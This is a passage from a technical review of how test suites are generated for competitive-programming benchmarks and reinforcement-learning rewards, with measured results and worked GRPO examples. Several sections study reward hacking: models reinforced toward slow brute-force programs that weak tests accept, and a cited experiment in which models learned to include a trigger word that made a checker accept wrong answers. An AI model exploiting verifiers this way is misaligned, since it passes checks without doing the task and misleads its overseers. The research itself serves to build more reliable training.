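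Large inputs are still sometimes needed to catch wrong answers. One problem asks for the smallest and largest values in a window that slides along a list of up to a million numbers. A program in the benchmark set aside space for only 510,000. It failed just two of the ten official tests, and a list with fewer than 510,000 numbers would not overflow that space.

The 60% ceiling applies to the selected programs, and good suites catch a larger share of ordinary wrong submissions. On 100 problems, tests written by Claude 4's reasoning version with the LCB method caught almost every program in the full set of wrong submissions, but just over half of the selected ones. Most wrong submissions are easy to catch, so a benchmark full of them hides the faults that a suite misses.

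Luo and colleagues started with as many tests per problem as the rank of its grid and increased the number to five times that. The first doubling brought the largest gains, and the curves then began to flatten. More tests of the same kind mostly caught programs that earlier tests had already caught.

### Tests for whole applications

The same gap between valid tests and strong tests appears outside contests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the written specifications of 165 command-line applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. The agents couldn't see the applications themselves. The typical specification exceeded 5,000 words, and the applications ranged from 538 to 1.6 million lines of code.

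The researchers ran each suite on the original application and on an average of 74 mutants, which are copies that a coding agent altered to break one requirement each. The validity rate is the share of tests that the original application passes. The mutation score, as before, is the share of mutants that the tests catch, but it counts only valid tests, because a test that every program fails would otherwise be credited with catching every mutant. A suite with 100 tests that all check the same button could have a perfect validity rate and a mutation score near zero.

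| Model | Validity rate | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

On average, the original applications passed 88% of the agents' tests, but even the best agent's suites missed almost half the mutants. When the same agents wrote the applications instead, those by Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 92% of the reference tests. These two agents could build most of what the specification required, but they could not write tests that reliably caught violations of it.

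The suites accepted bad programs partly because they were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, and Opus 5 about 9% fewer. The agents also left out combinations of inputs. One application has a search command that accepts several files, and its mutant ignores every file after the first. Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault, while Opus used two and caught it. Catching the fault required an input only slightly larger than the simplest case and far below any size limit.

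Other tests used a suitable input but checked the output too loosely. A mutant of the same application produced a script for the Zsh shell when asked for one for the Elvish shell. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the right commands, so the mutant passed.

Egashira and colleagues deliberately made the mutants hard to catch, and 73% of them fail exactly one test in the reference suite, so the scores are not estimates of how many real bugs the suites would miss. The scores also reveal little about slow programs, because the reference tests check only what the applications output.

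The researchers also checked whether the agents' tests were limited by uncertainty about correct outputs. They gave Sol the original application along with the specification, so it could run any input and see the correct output. Its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. More reasoning raised the mutation score from 31.3% at the lowest setting tested to 46.5% at the highest. Sol's main difficulty with these applications was deciding what to test.

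## What weak tests do to a model trained on them

In reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, a slow program that passes a small test suite gets the same reward as a fast one, so training makes the model more likely to write slow programs like that one.

### Eight attempts at the river problem

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

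advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the river problem. Two of the programs are correct and fast, four are correct but slow because they compare every pair of days, and two are the careless ones that print wrong answers.

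Six of the eight programs pass a small suite. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43, so a passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.43 = +0.58. If the suite also includes the flat river with 100,000 readings, only two programs pass. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation stays the same.

| Programs | Advantage, small suite | Advantage, with the large test |
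|---|---|---|
| 2 fast and correct | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 correct but slow | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 wrong | −1.73 | −0.58 |

With the small suite, correct programs get the same advantage whether they are fast or slow, but training still pushes the model towards comparing every pair if it learns which method to try. Both wrong programs also go through the data only once, so the one-pass approach succeeded twice and failed twice. Its average advantage is −0.58, while the average for comparing every pair is +0.58. The large test swaps the two averages. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, for example by counting how often a model's programs time out before and after training on small tests.

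On a hard problem, if none of the eight programs is fast enough to pass the large test, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The small suite would at least teach it to prefer a correct slow program to a wrong one.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages in the example but not their signs.

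### One model, two sets of tests

He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same set of about 5,000 problems, one with tests from TACO and the other with tests from HARDTESTS. All other settings were identical. They evaluated both copies on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts does.

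They also tried rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on a selection of its own attempts. They picked 4,989 problems for which Qwen3-4B had written at least one program that passed HARDTESTS and one that failed. They then built three training sets with one attempt per problem: one set of failing attempts, one of passing attempts and one of attempts chosen at random.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
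|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Reinforcement learning with HARDTESTS | 39.42% | 64.76% |
| Fine-tuned on failing attempts | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Fine-tuned on random attempts | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Fine-tuned on passing attempts | 36.00% | 60.00% |

Training with HARDTESTS raised pass@10 by more than eight points, which is about nine more problems out of 105. It raised pass@1 by only 0.94 points, or about one problem. Training with TACO lowered pass@1 by 1.53 points and raised pass@10 by about one point.

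Every fine-tuned version had a lower pass@1 than the original model, including the one trained on passing attempts, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have done some harm. The version trained on random attempts scored 1.25 points lower than the one trained only on failures, though it should have scored between the other two if the quality of the attempts explained the results. Chance may therefore account for differences of a point or so, and the pass@1 gain from HARDTESTS is about that size. The experiment also doesn't compare weak tests with strong ones, because HARDTESTS sorted the attempts for all three sets.

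The reinforcement learning result is more relevant, but it comes from one model and one reported run per test suite. For each run, He and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest validation reward in the first 100 steps. They take the HARDTESTS run's generally higher validation rewards as a sign of better tests. But if each run was scored with its own tests, the TACO run's rewards would be lower partly because TACO's tests reject more correct programs.

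That fault also makes the final scores hard to explain, because TACO both has smaller inputs than HARDTESTS and lacks output checkers. The experiment supports the claim that better tests train better models, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from catching slow programs.

### Other training comparisons

Three other papers trained models on competing sets of tests and measured the results on LiveCodeBench. *Klear-CodeTest* also used Qwen3-4B. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B on either the original CodeContests tests or their own replacements. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* used Qwen3-32B to compare five kinds of tests, including its own RobustTests, which target particular faulty programs. Another of the five came from *CodeContests-O*, in which Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026)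 repeatedly revised their tests after running them on known correct and incorrect programs.

| Model | Tests used for the reward | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | TACO | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Klear-CodeTest | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CodeContests | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CodeContests+ | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Written directly by a model | 65.75% |
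| Qwen3-32B | HARDTESTGEN's method | 65.25% |
| Qwen3-32B | CodeContests+ | 65.41% |
| Qwen3-32B | CodeContests-O | 66.21% |
| Qwen3-32B | RobustTests | 67.84% |

The TACO tests improved Qwen3-4B by 3.2 points here, although they lowered its pass@1 in He and colleagues' experiment. Among other differences between the set-ups, the Klear researchers removed every problem that the model never solved according to the tests in use, which would have removed many of the problems where TACO's tests reject all correct programs. They filtered separately for each test suite and kept 3,000 problems each time, so the run with TACO's tests and the run with their own may have used different problems. Training with their own tests gave better results than training with TACO's on medium and hard problems, and about the same on easy ones. This could be because their tests catch more slow programs or because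 they catch more subtle wrong answers.

For CodeContests+, tests that reject correct programs may matter more than tests that accept wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the original CodeContests tests broke the rules of their problems. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the original tests rejected at least 90% of correct programs. A group of attempts at such a problem will usually get no passes, so the model learns nothing from them. The 1.5-point gain may have come largely from making these problems usable again.

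The Qwen3-32B comparison gives the least support to the idea that small tests spoil training. Tests that a model wrote directly did half a point better than tests from HARDTESTGEN's generator programs. In both cases a reference solution supplied or checked the expected outputs, and each problem had about 40 tests. Half a point could easily be chance, but a large benefit from generated inputs should have been visible. Perhaps there was none because Qwen3-32B, like other strong models, already wrote few slow programs. The paper doesn't compare input sizes or count time-outs, so its results can't confirm this.

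Cai and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-7B on their tests improved its LiveCodeBench performance by 9.52%. With the much larger Qwen3-32B, the same tests beat CodeContests+ by only 0.8 points. Their tests accept more correct programs and reject more incorrect ones than the older suites, so these gains can't be attributed to reducing just one kind of error.

Zeng and colleagues trained three models with ACECODER's filtered tests, the kind that had at most five main dishes in the cafeteria problem.

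| Starting model | HumanEval Plus, before and after | LiveCodeBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base version | 53.0% → 78.0% | 28.7% → 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2% → 77.4% | 29.0% → 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 86.0% → 84.8% | 34.2% → 34.9% |

The base version, which had no training in following instructions, gained 25 points on short exercises in 80 steps, so tests like these can evidently teach a model a good deal. The model's score on contest problems, where speed matters, hardly changed. Tests that let slow programs through could explain this, but so could the fact that the training questions were also short exercises, and there was no run with stronger tests to compare.

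None of these experiments isolates the effect of tests that let slow programs pass. To do that, researchers would have to give two training runs the same problems and small tests, then add large tests to one and an equal number of small tests to the other. The large tests would have to be ones that every correct and fast program passes. Counting time-outs separately from wrong answers would then show whether the large tests had taught the model to write faster programs.

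### When tests reject correct programs

Added tests can also be wrong. Suppose the small river suite includes the hallucinated test with a level of −50, and one of the two fast programs fails it. Five of the eight attempts now pass. The rejected fast program gets an advantage of −1.29, while the four slow ones rise to +0.77. If a test has a wrong expected output that no attempt matches, all eight fail and the model learns nothing.

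In the RobustTests experiments, a validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests as invalid, but a manual check found that about 10% of those it accepted were also invalid. Training without the validator lowered the model's score from 67.84% to 66.02%. Keeping the validator but leaving out the new tests aimed at faulty programs lowered it to 66.91%. In this set-up, letting in more invalid tests lowered the score about twice as much as leaving out the targeted ones, although each figure appears to come from a single run.

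The researchers also tried a reward that is less sensitive to a single bad test. A program receives 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction it passes. This partial credit added 0.55 points with the validator and 1.19 points without it, so it helped more when more of the tests were wrong.

But partial credit can bring back the reward for slow programs. Say a slow program passes 36 of 40 tests and earns 0.09, while a wrong one passes 10 and earns 0.025. If two of the eight attempts are fast, the slow programs get −0.53 and the wrong ones −0.67, so the model still learns to prefer the fast method. If there are six slow programs, two wrong ones and no fast ones, however, the slow programs get +0.58, the same as with the small suite, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the tiny difference in reward. This helps a model that can't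 yet write a correct program, but it may also teach the model to settle for brute force.

### Which error costs more

Much of the theory on this question starts from the difference between two rates:

J = share of good programs accepted − share of bad programs accepted

J is a good program's expected reward minus a bad one's, and subtracting the group mean removes any reward they share. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that a model still learns when J is positive, though usually more slowly. When J is zero or negative, more training doesn't help and may make the model worse.

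In Gupta and Joshi's experiments with code, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same value of J. At J = 0.3, the scores were 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same pattern with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Its average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false negatives, and to 46.8 with 10% false positives.

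One reason is that a model training on hard problems writes more bad programs than good ones. If 20 of 100 programs are good, a 10% false-positive rate rewards eight bad programs, while a 10% false-negative rate rejects only two good ones. GRPO adds to this effect, as a few groups of eight attempts show:

| Programs in the group | The suite's only error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bad | Accepts one | The bad program gets +2.65 |
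| 1 good, 7 bad | Rejects the good one | No program gets any advantage |
| 8 good | Rejects one | The good program gets −2.65 |
| 7 good, 1 bad | Accepts the bad one | No program gets any advantage |

On problems the model rarely solves, a false positive reinforces a wrong solution, while a false negative only wastes the attempts. False negatives are the harmful errors on problems it nearly always solves. They also matter more when they affect whole problems, as in CodeContests, because they then shrink the training set.

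*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) randomly flipped test results during code training. According to Gupta and Joshi, with flips of up to 15% applied to whole groups, the models' best validation reward stayed within two points of the error-free run. But a small test suite accepts the same slow program every time, and the paper acknowledges that it does not model such persistent blind spots.

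Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested directly for persistent errors. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, using either the original tests (about three per exercise) or a separate set (about 105). He ran each version five times for 400 steps and fixed the main analysis in advance. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the weaker tests. On exercises outside the training set, the model trained with the weaker tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher.

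The weaker tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger test set or its inputs. In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage. But false positives did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the model was not learning to exploit the tests.

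This is the best evidence that weak tests can do little harm, but it may not apply to slow programs. The exercises were short, and the audit did not count failures caused by resource limits as wrong programs. The errors Zhang found were also specific to particular exercises, whereas a model can try every possibility on almost any problem with small tests.

Gupta and Joshi find that damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they describe, researchers altered the checker for some arithmetic tasks so that it marked wrong answers correct if they contained the word "python". The share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop. The damage grew with how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

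Brute force could meet both conditions. In the river example, half of the attempts already use it. With the small suite, the brute-force attempts always pass, while only half of the one-pass attempts do. J is still positive, at 1 − 4/6 = 0.33, so the theory for random errors predicts slower learning. It doesn't predict a shift towards brute force, because it assumes all bad programs are equally likely to pass. The harm should be limited where the model usually gets the fast method right, since brute force then brings little extra reward.

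One response is to trust rejections more than acceptances. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats rejected programs as reliable examples of what to avoid and accepted ones as not yet disproved. In its measurements, public code tests caught 82% to 91% of incorrect programs. The approach suits small test suites whose expected outputs come from a trusted solution, because a program that fails a valid, correctly labelled test is incorrect. It is riskier when a model wrote the expected outputs, because a wrong test may reject a correct program.

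## Letting programs write the inputs and trusted solutions the outputs

A language model doesn't have to write out 100,000 river levels to test a program on them. It can write a generator program, and for the flat river two lines of Python are enough:

```
print(100000)
print(*[700] * 100000)
```

These lines print about 400,000 characters. A trusted solution, such as the one-pass program, then computes the expected output in about a millisecond. The model doesn't need the space to write out the input or the ability to work out the answer. It still has to think of an input that would reveal a bug and write correct code to build it.

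### Six steps

In HARDTESTGEN, built by He et al., programs write the test inputs and trusted solutions produce the outputs. For each problem, GPT-4o receives the statement, one trusted solution, and two or three worked examples of each kind of code it has to write.

1. GPT-4o writes a validator and, if exact comparison of outputs won't do, an output checker.
2. It writes ten short inputs directly, modelled on the samples.
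3. It writes a random generator, which the researchers run 20 times. If the answers fall into categories, such as yes and no, it writes a generator for each category instead, and they run each one ten times.
4. It describes naive programs, works out which inputs would make them fail or run too long, and writes a generator for each such scenario. The researchers run each of these ten times.
5. The validator discards every input that breaks the problem's rules.
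6. Up to eight trusted solutions, all written by people, run on the remaining inputs. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, those outputs become the expected outputs.

Some inputs are hard to generate at random because they must meet a condition stated in the problem. In one of the worked examples, the input is a list of up to 100,000 sticks that can't form a polygon. Sticks of random lengths almost always can, so generating lists until one qualifies would take far too long. The generator should instead choose the longest stick first and then divide a smaller total length among the others. The validator can easily check that the longest stick is at least as long as all the others together. If a condition would take too long to check, the prompt allows the validator to skip it.

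### Fifty inputs for one problem

He and colleagues show the code that GPT-4o wrote for Codeforces 1141A. This problem gives two whole numbers, n and m, where n ≤ m ≤ 500 million. The program must print how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn n into m, or −1 if that is impossible. A good program divides m by n and counts the factors of 2 and 3 in the result. If n is 120 and m is 51,840, the result is 432, or 2⁴ × 3³, so the answer is 7.

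Each case is either possible or impossible. Two random numbers almost never give a possible case, so a program that always printed −1 would pass nearly any random test. GPT-4o therefore wrote a generator for each category and two adversarial ones. The direct input in this table comes from the paper, and the others are examples of what the generators could print.

| Kind of input | How the code makes it | Example | Answer |
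|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-4o writes it out | 120, 51,840 | 7 |
| Possible | Multiplies a random n by 2 or 3 repeatedly | 3,000,000, 54,000,000 | 3 |
| Impossible | Picks an m that is not a multiple of n | 40,000,000, 250,000,000 | −1 |
| Adversarial, wide gap | Picks n from 1 to 5 and m above 400 million | 1, 450,000,000 | −1 |
| Adversarial, edge case | Sets m equal to n | 37, 37 | 0 |

With ten inputs of each kind, the problem starts with 50 inputs. The generator for possible cases shows why a validator is needed. It starts with an n of up to 100 million, multiplies it up to 20 times, and stops once the result passes 500 million, but it prints that result even though it is over the limit. This happens in about 88% of runs, so the validator should discard roughly nine of the ten inputs. If the validator didn't check the upper limit, the trusted solutions wouldn't reveal the mistake,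 because they would divide 900 million by n as easily as 450 million and agree on the answer.

The generator for impossible cases misses a different kind of bug. A careless program might check whether m is a multiple of n and count the 2s and 3s in m/n, but ignore any other factors. For n = 1 and m = 5, it would print 0 instead of −1. The generator never produces such a pair, because its m is never a multiple of n, and none of the ten direct inputs is such a pair either. The wide-gap generator almost always catches the program, because its m is a multiple of n in about 46% of runs, and the quotient then nearly always has a factor other than 2 and 3.

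GPT-4o designed the wide-gap inputs to slow down a program that tries every sequence of multiplications, not to expose the fault they catch. With n = 1 and m = 500 million, that search makes about 20 million calls, which take a fifth of a second at a hundred million steps per second. A compiled version could therefore easily pass, though a Python version might not.

### Costs and losses

Using GPT-4o cost $0.23 per problem on average, or about $7,500 for the 32,500 problems that He and colleagues attempted. Checking a program against the tests took an average of 5.1 seconds on one processor, partly because the system stops at the first failed test.

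The pipeline produced tests for 81.9% of the problems, or about 26,600. The rest failed for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of problems attempted |
|---|---|
| All the trusted solutions were wrong | 6.62% |
| The agreement rule eliminated all the outputs | 5.85% |
| GPT-4o's code produced no valid inputs | 3.72% |
| Other reasons | about 1.9% |

The first reason shows that "trusted" is an assumption. He and colleagues prefer solutions from more reliable sources, starting with accepted AtCoder submissions and the solutions in CodeContests, followed by editorials on Luogu, a Chinese contest site, and TACO programs that pass TACO's own tests. A slow program can pass those tests, as the nested loops in the sum-of-products problem showed, but a slow trusted solution still gives correct outputs if it has enough time.

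Output checkers may be another reason problems are lost. For the 25.4% of problems that need a checker, the agreement rule uses it to decide whether two outputs are equivalent. If GPT-4o fails to notice that a problem has several right answers, two correct solutions may disagree on most inputs, and the problem is dropped.

### What the agreement rule may remove

The agreement rule can also remove good tests from problems that stay in the collection. With 40 inputs, two solutions must agree on at least 37, so the rule can drop up to three inputs and keep the rest. If a time-out counts as a disagreement, those three could be the largest inputs, or the ones whose structure makes the solutions slowest. If more than three time out, the two solutions no longer qualify as a pair. Having eight solutions helps because they form 28 pairs, and the rule needs only one pair that is fast enough.

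The rule may also delete a test that exposes a rare bug in a trusted solution. Wang and colleagues found such a bug while building CodeContests+. A submission to Codeforces problem 392D had passed the official tests but failed on one of their generated inputs, three lists of one number each. The correct answer was 3, and the program printed 2. If this submission and a correct one were the two trusted solutions, their outputs would differ on that input, and the rule would delete the test.

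Both risks should be smaller than with ACECODER's filter, because people wrote the solutions. He et al. don't report how many individual tests the rule removed or how large those tests were.

### Generators and validators that correct each other

HARDTESTGEN discards invalid inputs, while CodeContests+ lets the model try to fix the generator that produced them. In CodeContests+, one model-driven agent writes the generator and another writes the validator, both as C++ programs using testlib, a library Codeforces developed for contest problem setters.

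The generator takes its settings from the command line, and the agent also writes about 20 commands to run it. For a problem about a garden divided into squares, one command is `./gen -n 10 -m 20 -k 7 -type corners`. It produces a garden of 10 by 20 squares, the largest area allowed, with seven important squares placed in the corners first. Other types put the important squares in a line or a block, or fill the garden with the smallest or largest permitted values. Running a command again with a different label at the end changes the random seed and produces a new test of the same kind.

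If an input breaks a rule, the validator reports which rule and, where possible, the line. The generator agent uses this report to revise its code or commands until every input passes. The validator must also accept the sample inputs from the problem statement. If it rejects one, the validator's agent has to revise it.

The sample check can catch a validator that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient. The validator that Wang and colleagues print as a demonstration seems to be too lenient. It checks maps for a colouring problem in which no two countries may overlap, by looking for a corner of one country inside another and for borders that cross. If a map lists the same country twice, the corners of each copy lie on the other's border, and the borders coincide without crossing, so the validator accepts the map. So even though every test in CodeContests+ passes its validator, some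 tests may still be invalid.

The comparison with real submissions is better evidence. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million labelled submissions, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones per problem. They counted a problem as well tested if its test suite accepted at least 90% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones.

| Tests | Average tests per problem | Well-tested problems |
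|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 101 | baseline |
| CodeContests+, each command run once | 25 | over 80% more |
| CodeContests+, each command run five times | 98 | almost twice as many |

A quarter as many tests produced most of the improvement. The improvement came partly from removing invalid tests and adding output checkers, so it doesn't measure the effect of larger inputs. The results also don't separate slow programs from wrong ones.

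AFL++ is a fuzzer, a tool that tries to make a program fail by feeding it random and unexpected inputs, and it generates these without using the rules for valid inputs. In a trial with 53 programs, He and colleagues found that AFL++'s inputs caused about 70% of the correct programs to be rejected, compared with 13% for HARDTESTGEN. They attribute this to AFL++'s many invalid inputs.

### Agreement instead of a validator

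*Klear-CodeTest* describes a way to generate tests without a validator program. A model writes one generator for 80 regular inputs and another for 20 corner cases. Its instructions are to include inputs in both sets that catch brute-force programs. Two trusted solutions then run on each input within the problem's time and memory limits, and the method keeps the input only if both print the same output. The model receives crashes, time-outs and disagreements as error messages and can revise the generator up to three times. After two rounds, about 80% of the problems had enough tests.

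Checking whether solutions agree can reveal that an input breaks a rule nobody thought to write down. But two solutions can give the same output for an invalid input, as they would with the oversized numbers for Codeforces 1141A or a river with 150,000 readings.

The time limit could also push the generator back towards small inputs. When a trusted solution runs too long, the error message identifies the input as the problem, so the obvious fix is to make the input smaller. That is sensible if the input exceeds the permitted size, but the solution itself could be too slow. The Klear researchers confirmed their trusted solutions only on the tests that came with the public datasets, and many of those tests are small enough for a slow solution to pass. They report no input sizes that would show how often this happens.

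Problems with several right answers remain difficult. In a sample of 700 problems that needed an output checker, the model's first checker worked for 334. Asking a model to review and repair the checkers raised this to 426, or 61%. A checker counted as working if it gave the right verdict on more than 95% of 100 tests.

The final collection has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each. The Klear researchers report that their tests accept 91.4% of correct programs and reject 87.8% of incorrect ones, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for the generated tests in CodeContests. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers define a correct program as one that passes all the public tests, all the CodeContests tests and all of their own. By that definition, each set should accept 100% of correct programs. The researchers don't account for the gap, though repeated runs with different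 time-outs might explain part of it.

### Size as a setting

A generator that takes the input size as a setting makes it easy to test a program at several sizes. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses such generators to turn contest problems into reasoning exercises. The model has to answer each exercise itself, and trusted solutions compute the correct answers. The exercises grow as the model improves.

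They check that several trusted solutions agree on each generator's inputs at different sizes, and that its inputs of the same size lead to sufficiently varied answers. From 4,973 problems they obtained 2,739 working sets of exercises. The inputs are small by contest standards because each one has to fit entirely into a prompt.

Control over size doesn't guarantee a useful input. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the largest possible sum of a list of numbers when the signs of some numbers at the start and some at the end can be reversed. The generator, as printed, picks different whole numbers between 1 and 99. These are all positive, so the best choice is to reverse nothing, and the task becomes plain addition at every size. The second check wouldn't detect this because the sums still vary. The generator would also crash if it had to produce more than 99 numbers,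 and the five highest difficulty levels call for between 112 and 318.

A formal grammar can replace the generator program. In *LogiCase*, Sung, Aditi and colleagues trained a small model to translate a problem's input description into such a grammar, a set of rules that a standard program can use to build inputs. If the rules are right, every input is valid. For problems with simple input formats, asking ChatGPT to write the inputs directly gave a higher share of valid test sets (88.7%, compared with 83.7% for the grammars), but the grammars did better on more complicated formats.

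Sung and colleagues also compared input lengths, using human-written rules. They drew the sizes of long inputs from the full permitted range where possible, reduced that range to its logarithm for medium inputs, and took the logarithm again for short ones. In the river problem, a medium input would have fewer than 20 readings and a short one about five.

| Ten tests per problem | Incorrect programs caught |
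|---|---|
| Short | 71.1% |
| Medium | 73.1% |
| Long | 78.2% |
| Four short, three medium, three long | 83.4% |

The mixture caught the most programs, followed by the long tests and then the short ones. The short tests did surprisingly well, presumably because most of the programs had faults other than slowness. The long inputs were random, so they would have missed programs that are slow only on particular structures, such as the walking program on decreasing heights. When a long input took too long to build, the system fell back on the smaller ranges, so some of the inputs counted as long may have been short.

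### Better models write better generators

HARDTESTGEN's results depend on the model that writes the code. He and colleagues had four models write tests for 500 AtCoder problems. At the three easier levels, at least 95% of the programs that the tests accepted were correct, whichever model had written them. The models differed more at difficulty 4:

| Model that wrote the tests | Precision | Recall |
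|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 76.83% | 98.82% |
| GPT-4o | 84.18% | 98.03% |
| Kimi-K2 | 87.11% | 98.04% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.21% | 96.86% |

Trusted solutions supplied the outputs for all four models, so Claude 4 Sonnet's lead must come from the code it wrote, most likely because that code produced better inputs. Claude's tests rejected slightly more correct programs. He et al. conclude that newer models tend to do better on both measures, but Qwen3-Coder is newer than GPT-4o and had lower precision. All four models are now at least a year old, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

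### Problems without a trusted solution

A better model can't make up for a missing trusted solution. He et al. collected about 47,100 problems from 13 contest sites, and 68% of them had at least one trusted solution. After other losses, 56% of the collected problems ended up with tests. These were established contest problems, many with years of public submissions.

A newly written problem has no submissions. *X-Coder* describes training on tasks that a model invented, so no contest site has ever accepted a solution to them. Generators produce boundary cases and large random inputs for these tasks. *Solvita* (2026) describes a system that keeps the generator, the validator and the output checker, but has a model write the solver as well. In both cases, large inputs are easy to produce, but finding the right outputs for them is difficult.

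## Labelling outputs when no trusted solution exists

When no trusted solution exists, researchers have tried taking the outputs from either a brute-force program written by a model or a vote among many model-written programs. Code computes the outputs in both cases, but the tests can still end up small.

### Brute force in place of a trusted solution

In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for a program that met each problem's time limit and, separately, for the most straightforward program, however slow. They judged both programs only on whether the outputs were right, with no time limit.

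| Problems | Correct when asked for brute force | Correct when asked for a fast program |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval | 70.1% | 72.5% |

On the LeetCode and CodeContests problems, ChatGPT's programs were wrong far more often when it was asked to make them fast. A fast program usually depends on an idea that isn't in the problem statement, and if that idea is wrong, the program prints wrong answers. Asking for speed made little difference on HumanEval, where the exercises mostly spell out what to do.

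ALGO uses this gap to label tests. The model writes brute-force programs until one passes the samples, then writes a generator for random inputs. ALGO runs the passing program on those inputs and uses whatever it prints as the expected output.

A wrong brute-force program can mislabel every test for its problem. If 72.0% of these programs are correct, more than a quarter of the CodeContests problems would be at risk. Newer models don't seem to have solved this, since Luo and colleagues found most of ALGO's tests invalid, though faulty inputs may explain some of that.

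Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the tests gave the same verdict on a program as the official judge.

| Problems | Agreement, sample tests | Agreement, ALGO's tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 57.39% | 94.78% |
| LeetCode | 68.57% | 74.29% |

Agreement was higher on CodeContests, even though the brute-force programs were wrong more often there. This could happen if most of the tested CodeContests programs were incorrect, because a suite with wrong labels rejects nearly every program and so agrees with the judge on nearly every incorrect one. The study had 35 LeetCode problems, and the LeetCode percentages match 24 and 26 verdicts out of 35, so the improvement there may be only two verdicts.

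The tests were still useful for choosing between programs. ChatGPT wrote 20 programs for each CodeContests problem, and the researchers submitted one. The submitted programs solved 12.0% of the problems when chosen with ALGO's tests, 6.8% with tests that ChatGPT had written directly, and 4.4% with the samples alone.

However, Zhang and colleagues limited every input variable to a length of ten and skipped any input on which the brute-force program timed out. With ten river readings, the brute-force program has only 45 pairs to compare. Adding tests beyond about 30 per problem brought very little improvement, and the researchers suspect the limited range of inputs was one reason.

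### Seven letters for every wildcard

He and colleagues tried a version of this method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of their examples is the AtCoder problem ABC301C, which gives two equally long rows of up to 200,000 cards each. Every card shows a lowercase letter or the wildcard @. The program prints whether the two rows can be made identical by replacing each wildcard with a, t, c, o, d, e or r and rearranging the cards within each row.

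The answer is yes for the rows "c@t" and "tac", because the wildcard can become an "a". It is no for "b@" and "@@", because no wildcard can become a "b".

The fast solution in AtCoder's editorial only counts letters. If one row has fewer copies of a replaceable letter, the solution uses that row's wildcards to make up the difference. The answer is no if there are too few wildcards or if the two rows have different counts of any other letter.

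Claude couldn't solve the problem directly, but its brute-force program worked. The program tries every combination of the seven letters for the wildcards in both rows, sorting and comparing the rows each time. With k wildcards in total, there are 7ᵏ combinations. The times below are based on a hundred million combinations per second, which is optimistic because each one requires sorting two rows.

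| Wildcards in total | Combinations | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16,807 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 282,475,249 | 2.8 seconds |
| 15 | about 4.7×10¹² | 13 hours |
| 20 | about 8.0×10¹⁶ | 25 years |

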